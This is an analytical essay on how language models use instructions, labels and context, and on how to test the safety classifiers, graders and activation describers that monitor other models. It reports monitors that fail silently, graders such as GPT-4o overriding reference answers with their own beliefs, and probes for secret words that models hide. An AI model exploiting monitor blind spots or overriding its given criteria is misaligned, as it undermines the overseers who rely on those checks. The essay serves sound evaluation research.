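When Webson and Pavlick ran their experiments in 2021, many researchers assumed that instructions help models for the same reason they help people, by explaining the task. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates in five categories:

| Category | Text added to the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that...?" |
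| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as...?" |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes |
| Null | None |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They also included three sizes of T5 and three versions of T0, which is T5 trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions. Most models trained on 4 to 256 labelled examples, each placed in the template. The largest models got 16 examples, and GPT-3 received them in its prompt.

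With labelled examples, no model did significantly better with proper instructions than with irrelevant ones. Seven of the eight did significantly better with proper instructions than with null templates, so the added text helped, but its relevance made no detectable difference. Six models did worse with at least one of the two categories of misleading instructions than with proper ones. For GPT-3, proper instructions were significantly better than null templates but not than any other category.

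Without labelled examples, only the T0 models did much better than chance. T0++, which is the same size as the larger T0 but trained on more datasets, was the partial exception to the general finding. Its accuracy was significantly higher with proper instructions than with any other category. But it also scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered that question correctly would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

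The answer words mattered more than the instructions. After 32 examples, ALBERT was 22.2 points more accurate when "yes" meant that the sentence followed from the premise than when "no" meant this. One T0 model learned faster from a misleading instruction with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog" as answers.

Webson and Pavlick consider sensitivity to an instruction's meaning "necessary—but not sufficient" for understanding. It isn't sufficient because a model could respond to a familiar keyword without interpreting the rest of the instruction. It is necessary because a model that understands and obeys an instruction should do worse when the instruction describes the wrong task. But they recognise that people can understand an instruction and disregard it. A person given 16 labelled examples and an instruction that doesn't fit them might well follow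 the examples.

This makes the results with labelled examples weaker evidence than the results without them. In most of the runs, the models also trained with the misleading text, so they could learn to associate "Is this a sports news?" with the real task. The T0++ result avoids both problems, and the meaning of the instruction made a difference there, though a smaller one than it should have.

### Random labels in worked examples

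Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, asked the same question about worked examples. They put 16 examples in each prompt and replaced their labels with random ones from the same set of labels. Across 26 datasets, this lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. They describe the result as consistent over 12 models, counting each of six models twice, once scored by the probability of the label given the text (direct) and once by the probability of the text given the label (channel).

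They then changed other parts of the examples on nine of the datasets:

| Change to the examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Random sentences from elsewhere in place of the texts | A loss of 3 to 16 points in three of four setups |
| Random English words in place of the labels | A loss of 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

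Each of these changes could hurt performance more than randomising the labels. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly help a model recognise a task it can already do. By their account, the model gets the label set, the kind of text and the format from the prompt, and relies on its earlier training for the link between texts and labels.

### What the averages left out

The average loss is small, but losses on some tasks are large. Min and colleagues report a loss of nearly 14 points for the model GPT-J on financial news. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports a gap of 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels for GPT-J on a hate-speech dataset. Across 17 datasets, accuracy in one setup fell by about 0.31 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels, or about 31 points from all correct to all wrong.

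Some of the 80-point gap may come from how often each label appears rather than from the link between texts and labels. Suppose 90% of comments are harmless in both the examples and the test. A model that always repeats the most common label in its examples will score 90% with correct labels and 10% with reversed ones, without using the text of any comment. When the researchers balanced the example labels for imbalanced datasets like this, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The loss per percentage point was still 0.19 points for one model and 0.31 for the other.

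The paper also proposes a ratio for comparing tasks:

(S(right labels) − S(random labels)) / (S(right labels) − S(none))

This ratio is C/B, with random labels as the mismatched context. It is 0 if random labels help as much as correct ones and 1 if they don't help at all. The paper caps the ratio at 1, so it is also 1 when random labels are worse than no examples.

The advantage of correct labels over random ones also depends on model size. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested three families of models on 16 datasets. Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as the models grew, while scores with correct labels rose. The gap was small in small models, and most of the models Min and colleagues had tested were small.

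Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels instead of randomising them. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, far below the 50% expected from guessing. If it had given the opposite of its usual answer every time, it would have scored 9.7%. Its score is consistent with following the reversed labels on about 84% of the items and ignoring them on the rest.

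A model's confidence can also change without a change in its accuracy. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the log-probability of the correct label. Random labels in the examples lowered this log-probability for Llama 2 70B on all nine tasks. On film reviews, they lowered it for all four Falcon models, though only one lost much accuracy. Kossen and colleagues also gave models as many examples as their input could hold, and found that the effect of random labels grew with the number of examples. They dispute Wei and colleagues' claim that small models don't change their predictions when the labels in the examples are reversed.

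Another of their tasks required information that no model could have gotten from training. They took private messages between two of the researchers and asked models to identify who wrote each one. Almost all the models did better than chance, so they must have learned something from the labels in the prompt.

### Random, reversed or meaningless labels

Part of this dispute comes from the choice of control. On a task with two labels, half of all random labels are correct by accident. Random labels also contain no consistent rule, so a model that would follow a clear rule in its examples may sensibly fall back on what it already knows. Suppose three models all score 90% with correct labels:

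| Model | Random labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses the labels | 90 | 90 |
| Follows the labels if they show a consistent rule | Up to 90 | 10 |
| Gets confused by wrong labels | About 50 | About 50 |

The first two models differ by 80 points when the labels are reversed, but a null result with random labels can't distinguish them. Reversed labels also imply a particular wrong answer for each item, so a researcher can calculate how often a model gives that answer (its following rate).

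Krishna Kumar's study shows how the choice of measure can spoil this advantage. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can match both, so the rate is zero for any model. The study nevertheless treats the zero as evidence that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can't learn reversed labels. The rate at which a model gives the reversed label is more informative. On film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B gave the reversed label 7.5% of the time when the examples were labelled correctly and 52.6% when their labels were reversed. The labels clearly affected its answers, but a rate near 50% doesn't show whether it was following the reversed rule on some items or was confused.

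A weakness of reversed labels is that they conflict with the ordinary meanings of the words, so a model may read them correctly and still answer according to those meanings. Pan and colleagues avoided this conflict by replacing the labels with meaningless numbers, letters or symbols. They changed the assignment at random for every prompt because models tend to associate "0" with negative. The model then has to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of text. Given enough examples, the largest models scored higher with meaningless labels than with random ordinary labels.

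Using both controls can show what kind of failure occurred. Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM, a version of Google's PaLM trained on instructions, learned labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did. But when the labels in the prompt were reversed, Flan-PaLM's accuracy, scored against the true labels, never fell below chance, whereas PaLM's fell to 31% because it followed the reversal more often. Flan-PaLM could evidently learn from labels in its prompt, so it was probably giving more weight to their usual meanings than to the examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this explanation. It found that training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored models' ability to follow reversed labels, although the training data contained none.

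### Instructions made of random words

Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, came close to measuring the effect of form directly. They tested ten models on ten datasets, with four worked examples in each prompt. The full prompt also had an instruction at the start and a short question after each example and after the test item. In another version, they replaced the instruction and all the questions with random words, keeping the number of tokens the same.

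Random words contain no false information about the task, so they can serve as neutral content. In the table, the effect of form, f, is the score with random words minus the score with examples alone. The gain from correct content, g, is the score with real instructions minus the score with random words.

| Model | Examples alone | With random words | With real instructions | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
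| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 28.1 | 40.4 | 40.7 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 33.7 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| OPT-IML-Max 30B | 49.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.1 | 48.2 | 64.5 | −0.9 | 16.3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 48.8 | 52.7 | 63.4 | 3.9 | 10.7 |

Almost all of GPT-2 XL's gain came from the prompt's form, while all of Llama 2 70B's came from its content. Without the random-word condition, the test would have shown gains of 12.6 points for GPT-2 XL and 15.4 for Llama 2 70B, but not that the gains had different sources. Size is only one possible reason for this difference, since the models also differ in their training.

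Shivagunde and colleagues also replaced the labels in the examples with random words, and most scores fell close to zero. They concluded that labels must come from the right set. But they still graded answers against the original labels, so a model that followed its examples and answered with the new labels would have scored zero.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, looked for effects of a prompt's meaning on a model's internal representations. They added relevant, irrelevant or random prompts to texts, then trained simple classifiers to do a task using the model's representations of the combined text. Relevant prompts gave no consistent advantage. The prompts altered the representations, but their relevance did not predict which changes would help.

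Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all from 2018 or 2019. They chose small models because they assumed that any effect of relevance would appear at every size, but the results for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 70B make that doubtful. A trained classifier may also find the information it needs whether or not the prompt points to it. The study therefore provides little evidence about how current models use instructions.

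### Do the older results still hold?

The older results don't carry over well to newer models. In Krishna Kumar's tests, reversing the labels lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over eight tasks from 79.3% to 52.8%. In earlier experiments by Min and colleagues, all-wrong labels lowered the classification score of GPT-J, which is nearly as large, by about 10 points, though the tasks and the metric were different. The older pattern can still appear on a single task, as the results for matching questions show.

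Current coding agents can respond strongly to the content of an instruction. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-6-sol on programs whose existing code all followed one convention. The researchers wanted new code to follow the opposite convention, and counted how often it did in 60 trials per condition.

| Guidance | Trials with the requested convention |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
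| A code example | 38 |
| A written rule | 59 |
| Both | 60 |

Comparing a rule with no rule measures only the rule's benefit, so it normally can't show whether an unrelated rule would have helped too. Here an unrelated rule probably wouldn't have helped, because it would give an agent no reason to choose this particular convention. Testing a rule that asks for the existing convention would be a useful further check.

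The form of a prompt still affected whether a model followed its content. In one of the two settings, Sonnet adopted the convention in all 15 trials with a written rule and in none with a code example, while gpt-6-sol followed the example every time. In another experiment, both agents followed the rule in every trial, whether it was in the task description or in a separate instruction file.

Other tests of coding agents are less clear-cut. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined code that agents wrote in real projects with instruction files. The agents followed measurable instructions more often than not, but almost never followed some of them. Compliance alone doesn't show that an instruction had an effect, since an agent may do the same thing without it. *Harness-IF* (2026) addresses this by labelling each rule as matching, opposing or neutral to what agents do unprompted. Rules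 that oppose the default are the most informative, because the agent would otherwise be unlikely to comply.

None of these studies repeats Webson and Pavlick's experiment, in which models could learn the task without the instruction. But they do show that insensitivity to a prompt's meaning isn't a general property of language models. The older null results are best read as findings about particular models on tasks where the prompt's content was often redundant.

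### Crossing content with format

To separate content from form, a researcher can vary both in the same test. Suppose a speech recogniser's training data contained earlier speech in the prompt slot. A natural sentence is then the right format, and a line of computer code is the wrong one. The speaker says "warfarin", and the four prompts are:

| | Right format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Right content | "We'll keep you on warfarin for now." | "DRUGS=[warfarin]" |
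| Wrong content | "We'll keep you on heparin for now." | "DRUGS=[heparin]" |

These are invented percentages of drug names transcribed correctly, with a score of 60 when there is no prompt:

| | Right format | Wrong format | Effect of format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right content | 84 | 66 | 18 |
| Wrong content | 70 | 64 | 6 |
| Effect of content | 14 | 2 | |

The content effect is 14 points in the right format (84 − 70) and 2 points in the wrong one (66 − 64), an average of 8. The format effect averages 12. The difference between the two content effects, called the interaction, is

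(84 − 70) − (66 − 64) = 12 points

The recogniser therefore uses the drug name mainly when the prompt looks like speech. A researcher who tried only the code format would find a content effect of 2 points and might conclude that the model ignores its prompt.

A prompt in the right format raises the score from 60 to 70 even when it names the wrong drug. The wrong name may still do harm that the gain from the format hides, and a neutral prompt such as "We'll keep you on it for now" can reveal it. If the neutral prompt scores 74 and the prompt with the right name scores 84, then the format adds 14 points (74 − 60), the right name adds another 10 (84 − 74), and the wrong name lowers the score by 4 (74 − 70).

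The change in content must be the same in both formats, and prompts in the wrong format must still contain all the information. Several versions of each format are better than one, since a single code-like prompt may have its own peculiarities. The interaction should also be measured on the same items under all four prompts. If the two content effects vary independently and by similar amounts from item to item, detecting an interaction takes about twice as many items as detecting a content effect of the same size.

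Shivagunde and colleagues' results include a comparison close to this design. The content was either real instructions or random words. The format was either consistent, with the same question after every example and the test item, or inconsistent, with the question after only the test item.

| Model | Instructions | Consistent format | Inconsistent format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Real | 40.7 | 13.3 |
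| | Random words | 40.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Real | 64.5 | 35.1 |
| | Random words | 48.2 | 0.7 |

GPT-2 XL seems insensitive to meaning in the consistent format, where the content effect is 0.3 points, but the effect is 12.7 points in the inconsistent format. For Llama 2 70B, it rises from 16.3 to 34.4. When the same words come before every answer, even nonsense can mark where an answer belongs, so the model has to get more from the instruction itself once that pattern is removed. The inconsistent format also removes four repetitions of the question, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of consistency. Still, it shows that GPT-2 XL could make some use of an instruction's meaning, which the consistent format alone did not reveal.

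## Testing models that judge or monitor other models

Developers use some models to oversee others. A safety classifier decides whether a message breaks the rules, an automated grader marks answers, and an activation describer puts a model's internal state into words. Each should base its output on the evidence it receives, but can rely on something else instead.

| Tool | Main input | Context | Possible fallback |
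|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | A message or image | The policy to apply | A general idea of what is harmful |
| Automated grader | A question and a candidate answer | The reference answer | Its own answer to the question |
| Activation describer | A question about another model | That model's internal activations | The question's wording and general knowledge |

A judge or monitor that ignores the policy or reference answer in its prompt can still score well, because its own judgment is usually right. Most messages that break a company's policy would look harmful to a model that hadn't read the policy, and most reference answers agree with what the grader already believes. The model then fails in unusual cases, such as when a policy allows what most policies forbid, and its test scores don't predict these failures.

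### Deleting only the broken rule

Some safety classifiers read a policy along with each message, so that a developer can change the rules without retraining. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether three models use the policy: Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose language model; Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version that reasons in writing first; and DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to apply custom policies. In DynaBench, one of the paper's two main benchmarks, a policy lists about 14 rules on average.

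Deleting the whole policy lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 points, because the models called almost everything safe. This drop doesn't show that the models apply the policy's rules, since a classifier could produce it by treating any policy as a cue to be strict and flagging whatever seems harmful. The scoring also kept the original labels, so it counted "safe" as a mistake even though there were no rules left to break.

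Li and colleagues then deleted only the rule that the message broke, which changed the right verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". The verdict should change if the model applies the policy rather than its own idea of harm. The prompt keeps its form and most of its rules, so the mere presence of a policy can't explain a change in verdict. Qwen3-4B gave the right verdict in 64% of cases, Qwen3-4B-Thinking in 82%, and DynaGuard-8B, the classifier trained for this purpose, in 36%.

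These rates depend on which cases count, and Li and colleagues don't specify this. A message that the model already called safe can't flip to safe. If such messages count as successes, a model that calls everything safe scores 100%. This matters for Qwen3-4B, which misses most violations. F1 is a score that combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are right. From a model's F1 and accuracy, a reader can work out T, the share of all items that it correctly flags:

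T = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

The F1 scores given for the full policy match those on an altered version of DynaBench, where Qwen3-4B has an F1 of 26.9% and an accuracy of 63.1%. From these figures, Qwen3-4B correctly flagged about 7% of all items as violations. DynaGuard-4B correctly flagged 23%, so at least 23% of the items are violations, and Qwen3-4B caught at most 30% of them.

The flip rates most likely cover only the violations that each model had caught before the deletion. If the deletion test used the same items, Qwen3-4B had already called at least 70% of the violations safe, so it can't have flipped 64% of all violations, and 64% is unlikely to be the share it called safe afterward. If each rate does cover only the violations that model had caught, the three rates come from different sets of items, and Qwen3-4B's rate comes from far fewer items than DynaGuard-8B's.

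The test also needs a control in which the researcher deletes a rule that the message did not break. Any edit to the list may flip some verdicts, so even a 36% flip rate could be partly noise. Li and colleagues' other experiment suggests that this noise is considerable. They reordered the rules on a second benchmark, GuardSet-X, and reordering should not change any verdicts.

| Model | Accuracy, original order (%) | Accuracy, reordered (%) | Consistency of verdicts (%) |
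|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 72.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 77.3 | 77.7 | 89.1 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7 | 67.1 | 65.7 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7 | 74.2 | 86.7 |

DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points, while GuardReasoner-3B, a classifier that reasons in writing, gained 6.4. The order of the rules should not affect the verdict, so the gain is no more reassuring than a loss. Li and colleagues conclude that training DynaGuard-8B on policies eroded its ability to reason about them. Supporting that conclusion would require comparing DynaGuard-8B with the same model before this training, and Qwen3-4B is a different model half its size.

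Li and colleagues also propose a competing classifier, LPG, but they give no flip rate for it. They report its accuracy on the altered DynaBench, in which they shuffled half of the rule lists and deleted the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe examples. LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%. LPG's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than on the original benchmark, while DynaGuard-4B's was 12.3 points lower.

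Qwen3-4B gained 6.2 points from the same changes. It rarely flags anything, so its accuracy rises when deletions turn unsafe examples into safe ones. A model can therefore score well on the altered set by being lenient as well as by attending to the rules. Scoring the two versions of each example together avoids this problem.

### The same image under two policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for image classifiers that pairs the same image with different policies. For example, a policy for medical education may allow nudity in a clinical picture, while a policy for a family service forbids it. The benchmark has 2,000 cases but only 265 images, 262 of which are acceptable under some policies and unacceptable under others.

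Their paired score pairs cases that have the same image but opposite correct verdicts, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice and scores zero. The first two rows of the table are calculated assuming half the cases are unsafe, and the other rows are benchmark results.

| Model | F1 (%) | Paired score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every image unsafe | 67 | 0 |
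| Tosses a coin for each case | 50 | 25 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B almost never got both verdicts in a pair right. Its paired score is less than a tenth of GPT-5.4's, but its F1 is slightly higher, so a researcher who saw only F1 would think the two models about equally good at applying a policy. GuardReasoner-VL-3B would have had a higher F1 if it had called every image unsafe.

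The best model in the table is Song and colleagues' own, which they trained on pairs of this kind. Some of its advantage may come from familiarity with their style of policy, although it also scored 70.4% on policies absent from its training. The labels limit how high any model can score. Song and colleagues produced them by applying fixed rules to features that three other models had identified in each image. People who judged the images under the same policies agreed with 89% of the labels. If their disagreements were independent, they would match both labels in about 79% of pairs.

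The two scores can move in opposite directions. When Song and colleagues randomised how the policies appeared during the first stage of training, the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 rose by 7.2 points, but its paired score on new policies fell by 9.7 points. A developer who chose the training method by F1 would have picked the version that adapts less well to new policies.

### Graders with a swapped reference

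An automated grader usually receives a question, a reference answer and the answer to mark. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen language models in this role. For each question, they took the original reference and a false one, and wrote a full-sentence answer to match each. The grader marked each answer against each reference, so the correct mark depended on which reference it was given.

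For example, one question asked how many campuses the University of California has. With the original reference, 10, the grader should accept "10" and reject "126". With the swapped reference, 126, it should do the opposite. The paper's measure is the gap

accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

The correct grade depends on the reference, so a perfect grader has a gap of zero. Some swaps used a random answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, such as another person's name, and others used a plausible wrong answer written by GPT-5. The next table shows the gap in percentage points on two of the four datasets, SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (mostly questions about people).

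| Grader | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 13.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of such graders. GPT-5's results are evidence against that, since its gap was at most 2.8 points on every dataset. The version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering also did much better than the version that doesn't. Size alone didn't help, and some larger models had bigger gaps than smaller ones from the same family.

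They also describe the graders as disregarding the reference, but the detailed results show several different failures. When the reference is swapped, a grader that relies only on its own knowledge accepts the original answer and rejects the one that matches the reference, so it gets every case wrong. A grader that accepts only answers that match both the reference and its own knowledge rejects both answers and gets half the cases right. A grader that accepts answers that match either one accepts both and also gets half right. The next table compares these types with real graders on SciQ with random swaps.

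| Grader | Accepted the answer matching the swapped reference (%) | Accepted the original answer (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Follows its own knowledge | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Requires both to agree | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Accepts either | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 8.2 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 92.7 | 76.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 14.5 | 49.8 |
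| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.1 | 76.9 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3 | 57.9 | 36.2 |

GPT-4o mostly rejected both answers, and Qwen3 4B mostly accepted both. Their accuracies are fairly close, but a developer would have to correct opposite faults in the two models. Only the last two graders leaned towards their own knowledge, and neither did so consistently.

GPT-4o's written reasoning confirms that it read the references. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong, gave Shere Khan as the correct answer, and rejected the candidate answer that matched the reference. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right mark into a wrong one, and found that the model had overridden the reference in a similar way in all of them.

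Explicitly instructing GPT-4o to rely only on the reference cut its gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, so part of the failure may come from unclear instructions about which source to follow. A grader should normally follow the reference, which may be more recent than its training data. If the reference appears to be wrong, the grader can still mark by it and report the possible error separately.

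Lee and colleagues also tested questions on which the grader's own answer differed from the original reference, using the grader's answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, the gap nearly disappeared. They conclude that the graders can carry out the procedure and fail only when the reference contradicts their own answers.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In this condition, the original reference contradicts the grader's own belief, so accuracy should fall with the original reference and the gap should be well below zero. A gap near zero means the original reference did not especially hurt accuracy either. Perhaps the graders held these beliefs weakly, or recognised the correct answer when they saw it. Some contradictions were also slight. In one, the original reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o's own answer was "secularism".

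### Describing activations without seeing them

A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. An activation describer, or verbalizer, is a second language model that receives these activations with a question and answers in words. Researchers hope such tools can reveal information a model has but doesn't write. However, activations also encode the text itself, so a describer can roughly reconstruct the text and answer from its own knowledge. Such an answer reveals nothing about the first model beyond its input.

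*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on six tasks from earlier studies, such as naming a country's currency. It compared two describers, LIT (trained to read activations) and Patchscopes (not trained to do so), with an ordinary copy of the same language model that received the original text instead of activations. The scores are the share of correct answers, averaged over the six tasks.

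| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither describer beat the text-only model on average. With Llama, LIT did significantly better on two of the six tasks, both about athletes, and significantly worse on one. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which roughly matched LIT on most tasks. The tasks therefore can't show whether a describer reports anything beyond the text, though it may do so on other tasks.

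Li and colleagues then invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained only the model under study on their biographies. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, and LIT named the right country for 72% of them. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people, and LIT's score for countries fell to 3%. In the third, the names and facts were pure fantasy, and both describers scored zero on everything.

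The describers were apparently guessing from the name, and the shuffled version gives the clearest evidence of this. When they were given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original, stereotypical facts more often than the shuffled ones.

The zeros are harder to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. In a similar experiment with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained to read such facts from the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. Guessing would score at least 10%. Higher accuracy would have shown that the information was there for the describers to find.

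For a task to require activations, the text must not state or imply the answer, the describer must not have learned it in training, and the activations must contain it. Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the describer and the model under study answer differently when given the same text. If the describer switches to the other model's answer when it receives that model's activations, it probably got the answer from them.

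Researchers can also check directly whether part of the input is redundant. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models that explained another model's behaviour did almost as well without labels for the layer and word in question. The researchers then trained a model to recover the labels from the rest of the input, and it was right 98.7% of the time, so the labels were redundant.

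### Describers with another model's activations

Several later studies use tasks of this kind. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained describers on many kinds of question and tested them on information absent from the text, such as a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) went further by running the same text through three models, each with a different secret word: "moon", "ship" or "snow". The describer's answers differed across the three models, whereas a describer that only reconstructed the text would have had to give the same answer each time.

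The describer in that study was part of a natural language autoencoder. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, one half turns an activation into an English description, and the other half turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for closely reconstructing the original activation. Training starts with summaries of the preceding text as the descriptions, which is good reason to suspect that the describer learns to summarise text.

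*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a describer of the differences between a fine-tuned model and the original. Across twelve models with secret words, the describer named the right word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. For comparison, the paper also reports how often the describer named each word when a different word was the secret. Most words rarely appeared for the wrong model, but with Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret word. Naming "book" correctly is therefore much weaker evidence than naming a rarer word.

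Another approach keeps the words the same but changes their activations, which is possible because a word's activation depends on everything before it. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, give a describer activations for identical words from different contexts and check whether its answers differ meaningfully. This tests whether the describer responds to more than the words, but a describer that invents new details each time could also pass. Their benchmark tests for invented details separately.

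Bauer and colleagues also trained a text-only counterpart, which received all the text up to the same point but no activations. In one early run, it did about as well as the describer. They consider this result too uncertain to be strong evidence. If the result held on every task, they argue, describers would be no better than text-only models for monitoring, though they could still show what a particular activation contains.

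A describer can score poorly even when it uses the activations. Bauer and colleagues asked an earlier describer whether a model was being sycophantic (telling users what they wanted to hear). The describer answered "No" to almost everything and was right only 50% of the time. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a sycophantic example than for a non-sycophantic one about 83% of the time. It was using the activations, but its threshold for saying "Yes" was far too high.

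In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), the effect of removing activations also depended on the task. Without them, a trained describer did fairly well at classifying texts, probably because it had learned the format and the likely answers during training. It did much worse at retrieving facts and summarising. The paper uses mismatched activations only during training, so it doesn't show how they affect a describer that has already been trained.

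The describer in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) turns activations into text without seeing any question, so it can't guess an answer from the question's wording. A describer that does well on average may still fail on particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned describers with such blind spots, which are a serious weakness in a monitor meant to detect one of those concepts.

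Researchers have not settled how to evaluate these tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists the use of shortcuts as an open problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), from the same month, introduced tests of whether a description reveals that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up without saying so. All the scores improved early in training, but some fell with longer training, so a developer can't assume that more training makes a describer a better monitor.

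### Influence and proper use

In all these tests, a change in the output shows that the context influenced the model. To show whether the model used the context properly, a test needs cases in which the right answer changes with the context. These cases also let a researcher measure influence and proper use separately.

Suppose each test item comes with two contexts that call for opposite verdicts. Let R be the share of pairs in which the model gets both verdicts right, and W the share in which it gets both wrong. In the remaining pairs its verdict stays the same, so it is right once. Then

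share of pairs in which the verdict changes = R + W

accuracy = 1/2 + (R − W)/2

The first quantity measures influence and the second measures proper use. A classifier with R and W both at 30% changes its verdict in 60% of pairs but is right only half the time. One with R at 30% and W at zero changes its verdict half as often and is right 65% of the time. Researchers should report W as well as R, because a model that changes its verdict erratically could also have a high R.

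A drop in score can also come from unfamiliar input, as in the tests of drawing programs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a good control for this. To test whether part of a model's internal state carried its confidence, the researchers replaced that part on one question with the same part from another. Some replacements came from questions with the same level of confidence and others from questions with the opposite level. Both kinds introduced a state from a different question, so the difference between their results isolates the effect of confidence. In a test of safety classifiers, deleting a rule that wasn't broken would serve as the same kind of control.

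*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a stricter standard for experiments that move activations between prompts. A shift in the probabilities is evidence only that the inserted state affects the model. To show that the state carries a particular computation, inserting it must change which answer is most probable, and must do so more than inserting a state from a different computation with the same answer.

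The cases should also include both answers that the swapped reference makes wrong and answers that it makes right, because a grader can look reliable on the first kind and fail on the second. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted at least 97% of the original answers with the original reference and only 14.5% with a randomly swapped one, so it seems to follow the reference closely on those answers. On answers written to match the swapped reference, its acceptance rate rose from at most 3% to only 14%, when it should have risen to 100%.

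The rule deletions in *LPG* only change the correct label from unsafe to safe, so a classifier that became more lenient after any edit to its policy would do well on them. Testing the opposite change would mean adding a rule that forbids something harmless, such as any mention of a competitor's product, and checking whether the classifier starts to flag it.
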